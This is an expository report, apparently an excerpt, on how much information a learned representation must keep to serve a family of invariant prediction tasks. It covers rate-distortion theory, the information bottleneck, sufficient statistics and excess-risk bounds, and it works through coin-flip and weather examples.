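# How much information a learned representation must keep for a family of invariant prediction tasks

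## What do information, risk and invariance mean here?

In machine learning, a representation is a smaller object that a system computes from data and keeps in the data's place, so that later predictions have to be made from it alone. For example, a photograph might be reduced to a short list of numbers, or a recording to a transcript. How small the representation can be depends on what people will want to predict from it, which they usually do not know when they compress the data. An archive of photographs might be used to classify dogs next year and to detect hand-drawn pictures the year after. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem of making one representation serve all future tasks when those tasks are unknown or too many to list.

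Ordinary compressors such as JPEG keep whatever a human viewer would notice, whether or not a prediction task needs it. This is safe but takes a lot of storage. Dubois and colleagues estimate that an image takes about 1 MB to store, while a detailed caption, which is enough for typical image classification, takes about 1 kB. If there were only one task and it were known in advance, one could store the predicted answer and discard the image. The interesting case is between these two, when there are many unknown tasks that have something in common.

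X is the input, Z is its representation, and Y is the target, meaning whatever someone later tries to predict. The encoder computes Z from X, possibly with added randomness, and has no other access to Y. Once X is known, Z therefore gives no further information about Y, which is written as the Markov chain Y → X → Z. The task family is the set of targets that one representation has to serve.

### Information, in bits

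Telegraph engineers faced a similar ignorance. As Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), observed, they have to build a system that works for every possible message, because the actual one is "unknown at the time of design". What they can know is how probable each message is. Shannon measured the uncertainty of a random quantity by its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. With base-two logarithms the unit is the bit. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since the outcome is seldom a surprise, and a two-headed coin has none.

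Conditional entropy, H(X|Z), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. For example, let X be the sequence of two fair coin flips, which has 2 bits of entropy, and let Z be the number of heads. Half the time, Z is 0 or 2 and the sequence is certain. The other half, Z is 1 and one bit of uncertainty remains about which flip came up heads. H(X|Z) is therefore 0.5 bits. Z itself has 1.5 bits of entropy, and the two add up to 2 bits, as Shannon's rule for joint entropy requires.

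The reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information,

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

which here is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Mutual information is the theoretical measure of rate, the average number of bits needed to store or send Z. When Z is a fixed function of X, as the count is, the rate equals the entropy of Z. When the encoder adds noise, it is lower. Suppose Z is the first flip, except that the encoder reverses it one time in ten. Z still looks like a fair coin, with 1 bit of entropy, but it carries only 0.53 bits about X. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, warn against confusing the two quantities: the entropy of the codewords is normally not the thing to minimise.

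One inequality governs everything that follows. Under the chain Y → X → Z, processing cannot create information about the target:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it carries about a target. For example, let Y be the number of heads in the two flips. The full sequence carries 1.5 bits about Y, the first flip alone carries 0.5, and the noisy copy of the first flip carries 0.27.

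### Loss and risk

Information is useful to a predictor only if it improves the predictions, so we need a separate measure of how good predictions are. Log loss measures how bad a prediction was, as minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true outcome. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit, one who gave it 0.9 loses 0.15 bits, and one who gave it 0.1 loses 3.3 bits.

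Log loss rewards honest probabilities. For the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a forecaster who announces 0.9 loses 0.47 bits per flip on average. Announcing 0.5 raises the average to 1 bit, and overconfidence is costly too: announcing 0.99 raises it to 0.68. The lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach from a given observation is the Bayes risk, R[Y|X] from the input or R[Y|Z] from the representation. Because the best forecast under log loss is the true conditional probability, the Bayes risk is exactly the conditional entropy:

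R[Y|X] = H(Y|X).

The coin's entropy and the best forecaster's average loss are both 0.47 bits because of this identity.

Some targets are noisy and cannot be predicted perfectly even from the full input X. The right measure of a representation Z is therefore the excess risk, R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X], which subtracts the loss that would remain even with X. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) defines the same difference for a general loss function and notes that it is never negative. Anyone who has X can run the encoder to get Z and then apply the best predictor that works from Z, so having X can never be worse. Under log loss, the excess risk equals I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the number of bits of information about the target lost in compression.

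The tolerance, δ, is the largest excess risk that a user will accept on any task in the family. Setting δ to zero gives lossless prediction, which means that every task in the family can be predicted as well from the representation as from the original input. The input itself may still be impossible to recover.

### The rate-distortion function

What remains is to connect the number of bits with the harm done by having too few. Rate-distortion theory does this with a distortion function d(x, z), a non-negative number for the cost of representing x by z. The rate-distortion function is the minimum rate at which the average cost stays within a limit D:

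Rate(D) = min I(X;Z), over all encoders p(z|x) for which the average of d(X,Z) is at most D.

Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, work out the rate for coin flips when the distortion D is the proportion of flips that the decoder gets wrong. For a fair coin and D at most one half, Rate(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. If 11% of the flips may be wrong, the rate falls to half a bit per flip.

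Half a bit per flip is an average over a long block. An encoder takes n inputs together and sends one index out of M, at a rate of (log₂ M)/n bits per input, so 1,000 flips might be encoded in 500 bits. Storing every second flip and guessing the rest gets 25% of the flips wrong. Coding the block jointly brings the errors down towards 11% as the block grows. Joint coding helps even when the inputs are independent. Cover and Thomas compare the two approaches for normally distributed numbers. With one bit per number, separate coding leaves a mean squared error of 0.363 times the variance, against a limit of 0.25 times the variance for long blocks.

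By the central theorem, the minimum mutual information is also the lowest rate that codes can approach. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this in the proof-checking language Lean for finite alphabets, with input symbols drawn independently from a known distribution. A practical compressor that handles one image at a time is not guaranteed to reach this limit.

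Rate-distortion theory does not require Z to be an approximate copy of X, although in most textbook examples it is, and the distortion measures how far the copy is off. Yan and colleagues allow the decoder's symbols to come from a different alphabet than the source's. Dubois and colleagues state that the theory needs only a non-negative cost that depends on x and z, averaged over both, and at least one fixed z whose average cost is finite. For example, if X is a sequence of coin flips, the distortion can be zero whenever z gives the right number of heads, regardless of their order.

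This freedom means the user must choose a distortion that suits the purpose. Cover and Thomas give the example of a speech waveform shifted slightly in time, which sounds the same but has a large squared error. Tishby and colleagues draw the general lesson that an arbitrary choice of distortion is an arbitrary choice of features. For prediction, the natural choice is the worst-case excess risk over the task family. Finding that worst case seems to require a list of all the tasks, which the designer lacks, but invariance removes the need for one.

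### Equivalence and invariance

A designer who cannot name the future tasks may still know which changes to the input will not affect the answers. For example, making a picture a little brighter does not change whether it shows a dog. An equivalence relation, written x ~ x′, makes this exact by specifying which inputs count as equivalent. It must satisfy three conditions: every input is equivalent to itself; if x ~ x′ then x′ ~ x; and if x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″ then x ~ x″. The relation then splits the inputs into classes that do not overlap. "Differs by less than a millimetre" fails the third condition, because many small differences can add up to a large one.

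An invariant task is a target whose probabilities are the same for any two equivalent inputs:

if x ~ x′, then p(Y|x) = p(Y|x′).

The target may still be random, but its probabilities must be the same for all inputs in a class. Inputs from different classes may well give the same probabilities too.

A maximal invariant, M(X), takes equal values on two inputs exactly when they are equivalent, so its values label the equivalence classes. For rotations of the plane about the origin, the length of a vector is a maximal invariant. The vectors (3, 4), (0, 5) and (−5, 0) all have length 5, and some rotation carries each into any other, so length loses only the direction. For reorderings of a sequence, a maximal invariant is the count of how often each value occurs. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (Bloem-Reddy and Teh, 2019) describes this count as keeping the values and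 discarding their order.

Maximal invariants are not unique. The squared length distinguishes the same circles as the length, and for sequences of known size, the number of tails distinguishes the same classes as the number of heads. Dubois and colleagues show that any two maximal invariants are relabellings of each other, so when the classes are countable, the entropy of M(X) does not depend on which one is used.

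Maximal invariants are useful because, as *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) states, every invariant function of x is a function of M(x). The probabilities of an invariant task are such a function, so every invariant task can be predicted as well from M(X) as from X, and R[Y|M(X)] = R[Y|X]. Bloem-Reddy and Teh proved the underlying independence result for symmetry groups, assuming that the distribution of X is itself symmetric. Dubois and colleagues extended the result to any equivalence relation and dropped the symmetry assumption, which fails for photographs because upside-down ones are rarer than upright ones.

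### Ten coin flips

Suppose, for example, that X is the ordered record of ten fair coin flips, and that two records are equivalent when one is a reordering of the other. The invariant tasks are the targets whose probabilities given X depend only on the number of heads, which is a maximal invariant.

There are 1,024 possible records, all equally likely, so H(X) is 10 bits. Grouping them by number of heads gives eleven classes, from one record with no heads to 252 with exactly five. The entropy of the count is 2.706 bits, less than the 3.46 bits it would have if all eleven values were equally likely, because counts near five are more common. The remaining 7.294 bits of the record concern only the order.

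The 2.706 bits are again an average. A fixed-length label for eleven values takes 4 bits. A code with shorter labels for the more common counts averages 2.76 bits, and only coding many counts jointly can bring the average closer to 2.706. The figure also depends on both the source and the symmetry. With the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the classes stay the same, but the record has 4.69 bits of entropy and the count has 1.84.

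A poor representation can perform very differently on different invariant tasks. The table gives the Bayes risk, in bits, on three such tasks for someone who has the whole record, only the number of heads, or only the first flip.

| Target | Whole record | Number of heads | First flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of heads | 0 | 0 | 2.63 |
| Whether that number is odd | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of the ten flips, picked at random afterwards | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

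The count has zero excess risk on every task listed, including the last, where the target is noisy and a loss of 0.92 bits is unavoidable even with the whole record. The first flip has an excess risk of 2.63 bits on the number of heads but only 0.07 bits on the last task, so testing it on the last task alone could make it look like an adequate summary. A guarantee for a whole family of tasks must hold for the task on which the representation does worst.

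The theory behind such guarantees dates from 1959, when Shannon published "Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source with a Fidelity Criterion". IEEE's *Rate-distortion* traces the rate-distortion function to that paper. In 1999 Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck, which replaces the hand-picked distortion with the information that a representation keeps about one known target. In 2021 Dubois and colleagues considered all the targets that share an invariance, rather than one known target, and proved a theorem that gives the minimum rate for the whole family.

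## How little can a representation keep for one known task?

For a single known task, the answer comes from sufficient statistics, an idea developed a century ago for estimating parameters. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias ten times. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic because it contains all the information about the bias that the flips do, and their order adds nothing. The full record is sufficient too, but the number of heads is also minimal, because it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) traces the idea to Fisher's work of 1922 and points out that the classical statistician wants to learn an unknown parameter of the distribution, whereas in prediction the joint distribution of X and Y is fixed and the question is what to keep about each input.

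A representation Z of X is sufficient for the target Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) calls a sufficient representation minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z). Under log loss, the excess risk of predicting Y from Z instead of X is I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), so Z is sufficient exactly when Y can be predicted as well from Z as from X.

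The label probabilities p(Y|x), taken as a function of the input, are always a sufficient representation. They are also minimal. If Z is sufficient, all the inputs that can produce a given z must have the same label probabilities, since otherwise the input would give information about Y beyond what z gives. Z therefore determines the label probabilities, so it must carry at least as many bits about X as they do. The lossless rate for one task is H(S), where S is the label probabilities of X, provided that S takes countably many values.

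Suppose a weather station records one of four equally likely skies, A, B, C or D, and Y is whether it rains that day. The probability of rain is 0.9 after A or B, 0.6 after C and 0.1 after D. The input has 2 bits of entropy. Merging A and B loses no information about Y, because rain is equally likely after either. This leaves three groups with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The table compares this grouping with some others, in bits.

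| Groups kept apart | Rate | Information about rain | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 0.360 | 0 |
| AB, C, D | 1.5 | 0.360 | 0 |
| AB, CD | 1 | 0.253 | 0.107 |
| ABC, D | 0.811 | 0.296 | 0.064 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |

The lossless representation needs 1.5 bits to preserve 0.36 bits of information about the rain, so the rate can be several times I(X;Y). Below 1.5 bits, the rate and loss depend on which inputs share a group. Putting C with A and B gives a lower rate and a lower loss than putting C with D.

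### The information bottleneck

Merging is free only when label probabilities are exactly equal. In a large archive, every photograph might have a slightly different probability of showing a dog, and S would then be as detailed as X. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) gives the scarcity of exact minimal sufficient statistics as the reason why Tishby and colleagues turned to a trade-off. With a tolerance δ, their information bottleneck problem is

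minimise I(X;Z) over encoders p(z|x), subject to I(Z;Y) ≥ I(X;Y) − δ.

This is a rate-distortion problem in which the distortion is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D[p‖q] = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)),

the extra log loss of a forecaster who announces q when the true probabilities are p. The distortion between an input and a codeword is

d(x,z) = D[p(Y|x)‖p(Y|z)].

The logarithm in the distortion splits into two terms, which can be averaged over x and z separately. The p(y|x) term averages to −H(Y|X), and the p(y|z) term averages to H(Y|Z) because z adds nothing about y once x is known. The average distortion is their sum, H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), which is the excess risk. In the example, if C is grouped with A and B, their shared forecast is 0.8. The divergence is then 0.053 bits for A and for B, 0.151 for C and 0 for D, which gives the average of 0.064 bits in the table.

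Rate-distortion theory needs a fixed distortion function, but p(Y|z) depends on the encoder. We can instead let each codeword stand for a forecast q and use D[p(Y|x)‖q] as the distortion. The minimum rate is the same, because the best forecasts for any encoder are p(Y|z). Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* that this distortion is log loss up to a constant, which is the loss that remains even when the input is known.

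Tishby and colleagues replace the constraint with a weight β and minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y). Setting the derivative to zero gives three equations that an optimal encoder must satisfy together:

p(z|x) = p(z) · 2^(−β D[p(Y|x)‖p(Y|z)]) / N(x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

Here N(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. In the first equation, the encoder maps each input mostly to common codewords whose label probabilities are close to the input's own. A larger β penalises a mismatch in label probabilities more heavily. Skies A and B have the same divergence from every codeword, so the optimal encoder gives them the same codeword probabilities at every β.

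One solves the equations by starting from a guess and applying them in turn. Suppose β is 5 and there are two codewords, one for A, B and C with a forecast of 0.8, and one for D with a forecast of 0.1. The first equation assigns C to the first codeword with probability 0.987, and D to the same codeword with probability 0.010. The other two equations update the frequencies and forecasts, and then all three are applied again. Tishby and colleagues prove that this converges, because each step can only lower a quantity that cannot fall below zero. They do not prove that the result is the best encoder, and different starting guesses can lead to different results. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise claims only local convergence, although the problem has an equivalent convex form.

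### Minimality and nuisances

A photograph of a handwritten digit depends on the slant of the writing and the lighting as well as on the digit. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable N that affects the input but is independent of the target, so that I(Y;N) = 0. A representation is invariant to N if I(Z;N) = 0. They show that anyone who makes a sufficient representation smaller also limits what it can contain about nuisances:

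I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The proof starts from the data-processing inequality, which gives I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(X;Z) because Z depends on Y and N only through X. The left side equals I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N) by the chain rule for mutual information. Because Y and N are independent, I(Z;Y|N) is at least I(Z;Y), which equals I(X;Y) when Z is sufficient.

For the converse, Achille and Soatto prove that when the target is discrete, one can always write the input as a function of the target and some nuisance N. For this nuisance the inequality becomes an equality, apart from a residual ε between 0 and H(Y|X):

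I(Z;N) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) − ε.

If the input determines the label, the residual is zero, and a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances exactly when its rate equals I(X;Y). A designer can therefore remove all nuisances without listing them, by lowering the rate to I(X;Y) while keeping the representation sufficient.

The equivalence is weaker when labels are noisy. Achille and Soatto argue that H(Y|X) is usually zero or negligible next to I(X;Z), but in the weather example it is 0.59 bits. The minimal sufficient representation has a rate of 1.5 bits, so it still contains at least 1.5 − 0.36 − 0.59 = 0.55 bits about some variable that is independent of the rain. It must keep this information because a forecaster needs to tell C from A and B to give accurate probabilities.

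Achille and Soatto illustrate the effect with a network that classifies 40 attributes of faces. They trained a second network to reconstruct each image from the first one's representation. As they increased a penalty on the information in the first network's weights, the backgrounds and hair styles in the reconstructions became more random, but the facial features remained. This penalty limits I(X;Z) only indirectly, so the experiment is suggestive but does not directly test the inequality.

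### When the input determines the label

Many classification tasks treat the label as a function of the input, Y = f(X). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) point out in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that this holds automatically in a training set where each input occurs once. When Y = f(X), the lossless rate is H(Y), because a sufficient representation must have I(Z;Y) = H(Y), its rate cannot be lower than I(Z;Y), and storing only the label achieves this minimum. For ten equally common digits, the lossless rate is 3.32 bits, regardless of image size.

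At rates up to H(Y), the best representation keeps one bit about the label for each bit of rate, so the trade-off is a straight line. The data-processing inequality gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), and an encoder can reach this limit by storing the label with probability α and a blank otherwise, which makes both quantities equal to αH(Y). Raising the rate above H(Y) preserves no more information about the label.

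This straight line is a problem for the weighted objective. Since I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y),

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(Z;Y).

If β is below 1, the right side is never negative, and only a representation that keeps nothing reaches the minimum of zero. If β is above 1, the right side is lowest when I(Z;Y) is as large as possible, and storing the label exactly achieves the minimum of (1 − β)H(Y). At β = 1, every point on the line is equally good. The optimal rate therefore jumps from zero to H(Y) as β passes 1, so one cannot get a 2-bit representation of the digits by adjusting β.

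Kolchinsky and colleagues repair this by squaring the rate. They maximise

I(Z;Y) − λ I(X;Z)²,

where λ is a positive weight. On the straight line, a rate of r bits scores r − λr², which is highest at r = 1/(2λ). A weight of 0.25 thus gives the 2-bit representation, and any positive weight up to about 0.15 gives the full 3.32 bits. The method also works for curved trade-offs, because the penalty for one more bit grows with the rate while its benefit never does. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, show that the square is one of a whole family of convex penalties. When the shape of the trade-off is known, they also give the exact weight for a desired rate, so that a single optimisation is enough.

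Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-number bottleneck. Whatever the weight on the rate, 1/β, the ordinary objective led to only three kinds of solution: the representation kept about 11.5 bits with no compression, about 3.3 bits with one tight cluster per digit, or no information. It dropped to no information at a weight of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 1, which they attribute to imperfect optimisation. With the squared penalty, the network formed ten, six, three or one clusters depending on the weight.

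The intermediate solutions were not very useful. One three-cluster solution put 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs grouped the digits differently. The objective does not reward grouping digits that look alike, and a representation that stores the label some of the time and a blank otherwise would score just as well. For lossless prediction, the jump is harmless and even convenient, because every β above 1 has the same solution.

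### Compressing the label probabilities

If the label probabilities S are all that matters, one could compute them first and compress only those. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proves that this loses nothing at any rate. Take any encoder p(z|x) and replace it by its average over the inputs that share the same S. The information about Y stays the same, and because S is a function of X,

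I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S).

The averaged encoder has a rate of I(S;Z), so the original encoder wasted I(X;Z|S) bits. In the weather example, storing the sky wastes half a bit on average, because half of the time the record contains one bit that only distinguishes A from B.

Harremoës and Tishby sketched the result for finite alphabets in 2007. Armstrong extends it to general inputs and any sufficient statistic, and also proves a version for actual codes. For a finite label set under log loss, the best achievable loss is the same whether the code uses S or X, for every block length and number of messages. The equalities require S to be exactly sufficient. A hard predicted label is seldom sufficient because it usually discards the probabilities.

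Nobody knows the exact label probabilities of real photographs. *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function* (2026) shows that an approximation can be enough. One can replace the input with a variable whose number of values depends only on the number of labels and a chosen error, and still nearly preserve the best trade-off. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, bounded the loss from using an approximate statistic and tested the approach on four image datasets. They trained a classifier with no limit on the rate, froze it, and then trained a small compressor on its ten output probabilities for each of eight trade-off weights. Average accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 57.3% for networks trained end to end at each weight, and training took about an eighth as much arithmetic.

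This advantage must come from the training, because at the information-theoretic optimum a compressor that receives only the probabilities can do no better than one that receives the whole image. Most of the advantage appeared under strong compression, where the end-to-end networks collapsed. The form of the compressor also matters. Tavakoli and Bose give an example in which the statistic is exactly sufficient, but a compressor that can only add Gaussian noise still falls short of the optimum.

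### When only the decision matters

The results so far assume log loss, under which a forecaster must report accurate probabilities. A user who only wants the best decision under one fixed loss may need less information. Sevetlidis calls a representation Z Bayes-sufficient if some rule using only Z makes an optimal decision for almost every input. When each input has a single best decision, the smallest such representation groups the inputs by that decision.

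In the weather example, suppose the user only guesses whether it will rain, and all wrong guesses are equally bad. The best guess is rain after A, B and C, whose probabilities of rain are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and no rain after D. A representation that stores only the guess has a rate of 0.81 bits instead of 1.5. The user is wrong 17.5% of the time, as often as someone who sees the sky. Under log loss, the same representation has an excess risk of 0.064 bits, because it doesn't distinguish a 0.6 probability of rain from 0.9.

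Other losses require different groupings. Under squared loss, inputs can share a group if the target has the same average value for each of them, even if its distribution otherwise differs. When two predictions are equally good for an input, additional merging is possible. For example, a sky with a 0.5 probability of rain could join either group, so there may be no unique smallest grouping.

Sevetlidis compared storing the whole input with storing only its likelier label, using ten equally likely inputs. Five had probabilities of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for one label, and the other five had the same probabilities for the opposite label. Storing the input takes 3.32 bits. Storing only the likelier label takes 1 bit and gives the same accuracy, but it raises the log loss from 0.73 to 0.81 bits. The additional 2.32 bits are useful here only to someone who needs the probabilities.

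Trained networks can keep information that their loss does not require. Sevetlidis trained networks to recognise the biological family of the organism in a photograph, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the species from their representations. With 277 species, the classifier was right 43% of the time from a 512-number representation and 32% from a 64-number one. Some of this species information may come from earlier training, since all the networks started from one already trained on other images, and a classifier on that original network reached 46%.

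Keeping only the decision is also risky if the loss might change. Suppose the weather user later has to decide whether to cancel an outdoor event, and cancelling is worthwhile only if the probability of rain is above 0.7. The user should then cancel after A and B but not after C. But the stored guess is the same for all three skies, and their average probability of rain is 0.8, so the user would cancel after all of them. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) studies such cases, in which two losses require different groupings of the same data. The 1.5-bit representation avoids the problem because it keeps the probability of rain, which is enough to find the best decision under any loss that depends only on the decision and the rain.

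## How much accuracy can a compressed representation lose?

Most compressed representations preserve a target's probabilities only approximately, and the designer may not know whether later users will care about log loss, error rates or money. For each of these measures, the amount of information about the target lost in Z puts an upper bound on how much worse predictions can get.

### The information that Z dropped

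The conditional mutual information

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

measures how much someone who already has Z would learn about Y, on average, by also seeing X. Once X is known, Z adds nothing about Y, so H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X). The right side is then the difference between the two Bayes risks under log loss:

R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X] = I(X;Y|Z).

This is another way of writing I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), and Tavakoli and Bose call it the sufficiency deficit.

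Both Bayes risks are the expected losses of the best possible predictors. A trained predictor that outputs q(Y|Z) has an expected log loss of H(Y|Z) plus the average divergence D[p(Y|Z)‖q(Y|Z)], and the same holds for a predictor that uses X. Comparing two trained predictors therefore mixes the effect of the dropped information with the predictors' own errors, and can even favour the compressed input. In the weather example, a forecaster who sees the whole sky but announces 0.99 instead of 0.9 after A and B has an average loss 0.104 bits above the minimum. A forecaster whose record merges A, B and C, but who correctly announces 0.8 and 0.1, has an average loss 0.064 bits above it. Limited training data or computing power can cause such errors, but doesn't change I(X;Y|Z).

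### From dropped information to wrong decisions

Many users care about a loss with a fixed range, such as the proportion of wrong guesses. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X] ≤ √(I(X;Y|Z)/2),

with the information in nats. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, about 1.44 bits.

The proof has someone who knows only Z imitate someone who knows X. *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) credits this short version to Or Ordentlich. Let f be the best rule for deciding from X. Given only Z=z, the person draws a substitute input X′ from p(X|Z=z) and decides f(X′). In the weather example, someone whose record shows "A, B or C" picks one of the three at random and acts as if that had been the sky. This strategy cannot beat the best rule that uses Z, so its expected loss is at least R[Y|Z].

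The real input X may be related to Y even when Z is known, whereas the substitute X′ is independent of Y given Z. Let P be the joint distribution of (Y, X, Z) and Q that of (Y, X′, Z). The total variation distance TV(P,Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than this distance, so

R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X] ≤ TV(P,Q).

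Pinsker's inequality gives TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D[P‖Q]/2), with the divergence in nats. Q differs from P only in making X and Y independent given Z, so D[P‖Q] = I(X;Y|Z), which completes the proof.

If a representation loses 0.02 nats of information about the target, the excess risk is at most 0.1, or ten percentage points of error. To guarantee at most one percentage point, it can lose only 0.0002 nats. In general, the excess risk is at most δ if I(X;Y|Z) ≤ 2δ²/c², where c is the largest possible loss (1 in these examples). Györfi and colleagues call a representation universally δ-lossless for a class of losses if its excess risk is at most δ under every loss in the class. They point out that this gives a reason to use the information bottleneck even when nobody will use log loss, because maximising I(Z;Y) at a given rate minimises an upper bound on the excess risk under every bounded loss.

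The square root in the bound is unavoidable in general. Suppose X is a fair coin flip, Y agrees with it 60% of the time, and Z retains no information about X. The dropped information is 0.0201 nats, so the error rate can rise by at most 0.1003. It actually rises by 0.1, from 0.4 to 0.5, which nearly equals the bound.

### When the bound is loose

Under a loss between 0 and 1, the excess cannot be more than 1, so the bound is useless once Z has dropped 2 nats. With continuous data, the dropped information can be infinite. For example, let the target be the input itself, a random number between 0 and 1, and let Z be that number rounded to three decimals. The digits beyond the third contain infinitely many bits, but the mean squared error is below one ten-millionth. Omanwar and colleagues replace the mutual information with other divergences, including a Jensen–Shannon divergence that is always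 finite. Some of these bounds are tighter in their numerical examples.

The bound is also loose when the loss does not depend on the information missing from Z. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the target has two coordinates and only errors in the first affect the loss. The excess risk is zero once the first coordinate is known, even though information about the second is still missing, so no constant multiple of √I(X;Y|Z) is a general lower bound on the excess risk.

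For particular losses and targets, one can drop the square root:

- **Almost no noise.** For losses between 0 and 1, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that R[Y|Z] ≤ 2R[Y|X] + 3I(X;Y|Z). If the full input allows perfect decisions, dropping 0.0002 nats costs at most 0.0006 instead of 0.01.
- **Squared error.** If the target lies between −b and b, the excess is at most 2b² I(X;Y|Z), as Xu and Raginsky (2020) show in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*. In the coin example, with Y coded as 0 or 1, b is one half after centring. The bound is then 0.01, and the mean squared error does rise by 0.01, from 0.24 to 0.25.
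- **Investment.** For an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, Györfi and colleagues prove that degraded side information lowers the best rate by at most the information it lost about the returns.

Xu and Raginsky study learning from examples. The person with the full input corresponds to someone who knows the model's true parameters, and the person with Z corresponds to a learner who has only training data. The minimum excess risk is the extra loss that the best possible learner incurs by not knowing the parameters. Their proof uses the same substitution, with parameters that the learner draws at random given the data.

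The improved bound counts only the information in the best decision f(X), so in this report's notation I(f(X);Y|Z) replaces I(X;Y|Z). This can make the bound much tighter. For example, a record that merges A, B and C loses no information about the best guess of whether it will rain, so the improved bound for guessing is zero, which is correct, whereas the original bound is 0.149.

Both works also cover some unbounded losses, provided that large losses are rare enough. A random quantity U is σ²-sub-Gaussian if, for every λ, the average of exp(λ(U − E[U])) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Its tails then shrink at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Györfi and colleagues require the loss of a nearly optimal rule to satisfy this condition given Z, separately for each value y of the target, and they let σ² depend on y. Their bound is

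R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X] ≤ √(2 E[σ²(Y)] I(X;Y|Z)).

For a loss between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4, which gives the earlier formula. The condition also holds for squared error when the target is a bounded function of X plus independent noise with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. Xu and Raginsky's corresponding result requires a single σ² that works for every observation, so it does not cover some of these noise distributions.

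Györfi and colleagues need a stronger assumption for their corollary that the excess risk vanishes under every bounded loss. They assume only that the distribution of the representation Z converges to the distribution of X. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Z is the fractional part of 2X, for example, Z has the same distribution as X but gives no information about which half of the interval X was in. For a target with finitely many values, the conclusion does hold if Z itself converges to X in probability, as the output of an increasingly fine quantiser does.

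### All decisions about one target

The square-root bound covers every loss between 0 and 1, but it does not tell a designer which of two representations to prefer. David Blackwell studied that question in the early 1950s. His theorem, which *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) states for random variables, compares two observations Z and V of the same target. Someone does at least as well with Z as with V in every decision problem about Y exactly when they can simulate V from Z. This means that there is a random rule q(v|z), which does not look at Y, such that

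p(v|y) = Σ_z q(v|z) p(z|y) for every y.

If V can be simulated from Z, then Z is at least as good as V for every decision problem, since anyone with Z can simulate V and use the best rule for V. The converse is more surprising because a single simulation has to work for all decision problems. By a minimax argument, if no simulation worked for every problem, there would be one problem on which all of them failed, and V would be better than Z on that problem.

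Often neither representation can simulate the other. In the weather example, suppose one user guesses whether it will rain, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, and another decides whether to cancel the outdoor event. The second user's loss is 1 for a needless cancellation and 3/7 for a rained-out event, which gives the same threshold of 0.7 as before. The table gives each user's excess risk, the largest excess risk on any decision about rain with losses between 0 and 1, and the square-root bound.

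| Groups kept apart | Information dropped, in nats | Guessing | Cancelling | Worst decision | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, CD | 0.074 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| ABC, D | 0.045 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.149 |
| none | 0.249 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.220 | 0.353 |

Each grouping harms one user but not the other, and the grouping that keeps more information about rain is worse for the event planner. Györfi and colleagues prove that only a sufficient representation has zero excess risk under every loss.

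The "worst decision" column is Lucien Le Cam's deficiency, which dates from 1964. It measures how badly the best simulation of X from Z fails. With the target's distribution fixed, it is

min over q(x′|z) of Σ_y p(y) TV(p(x|y), p(x′|y)),

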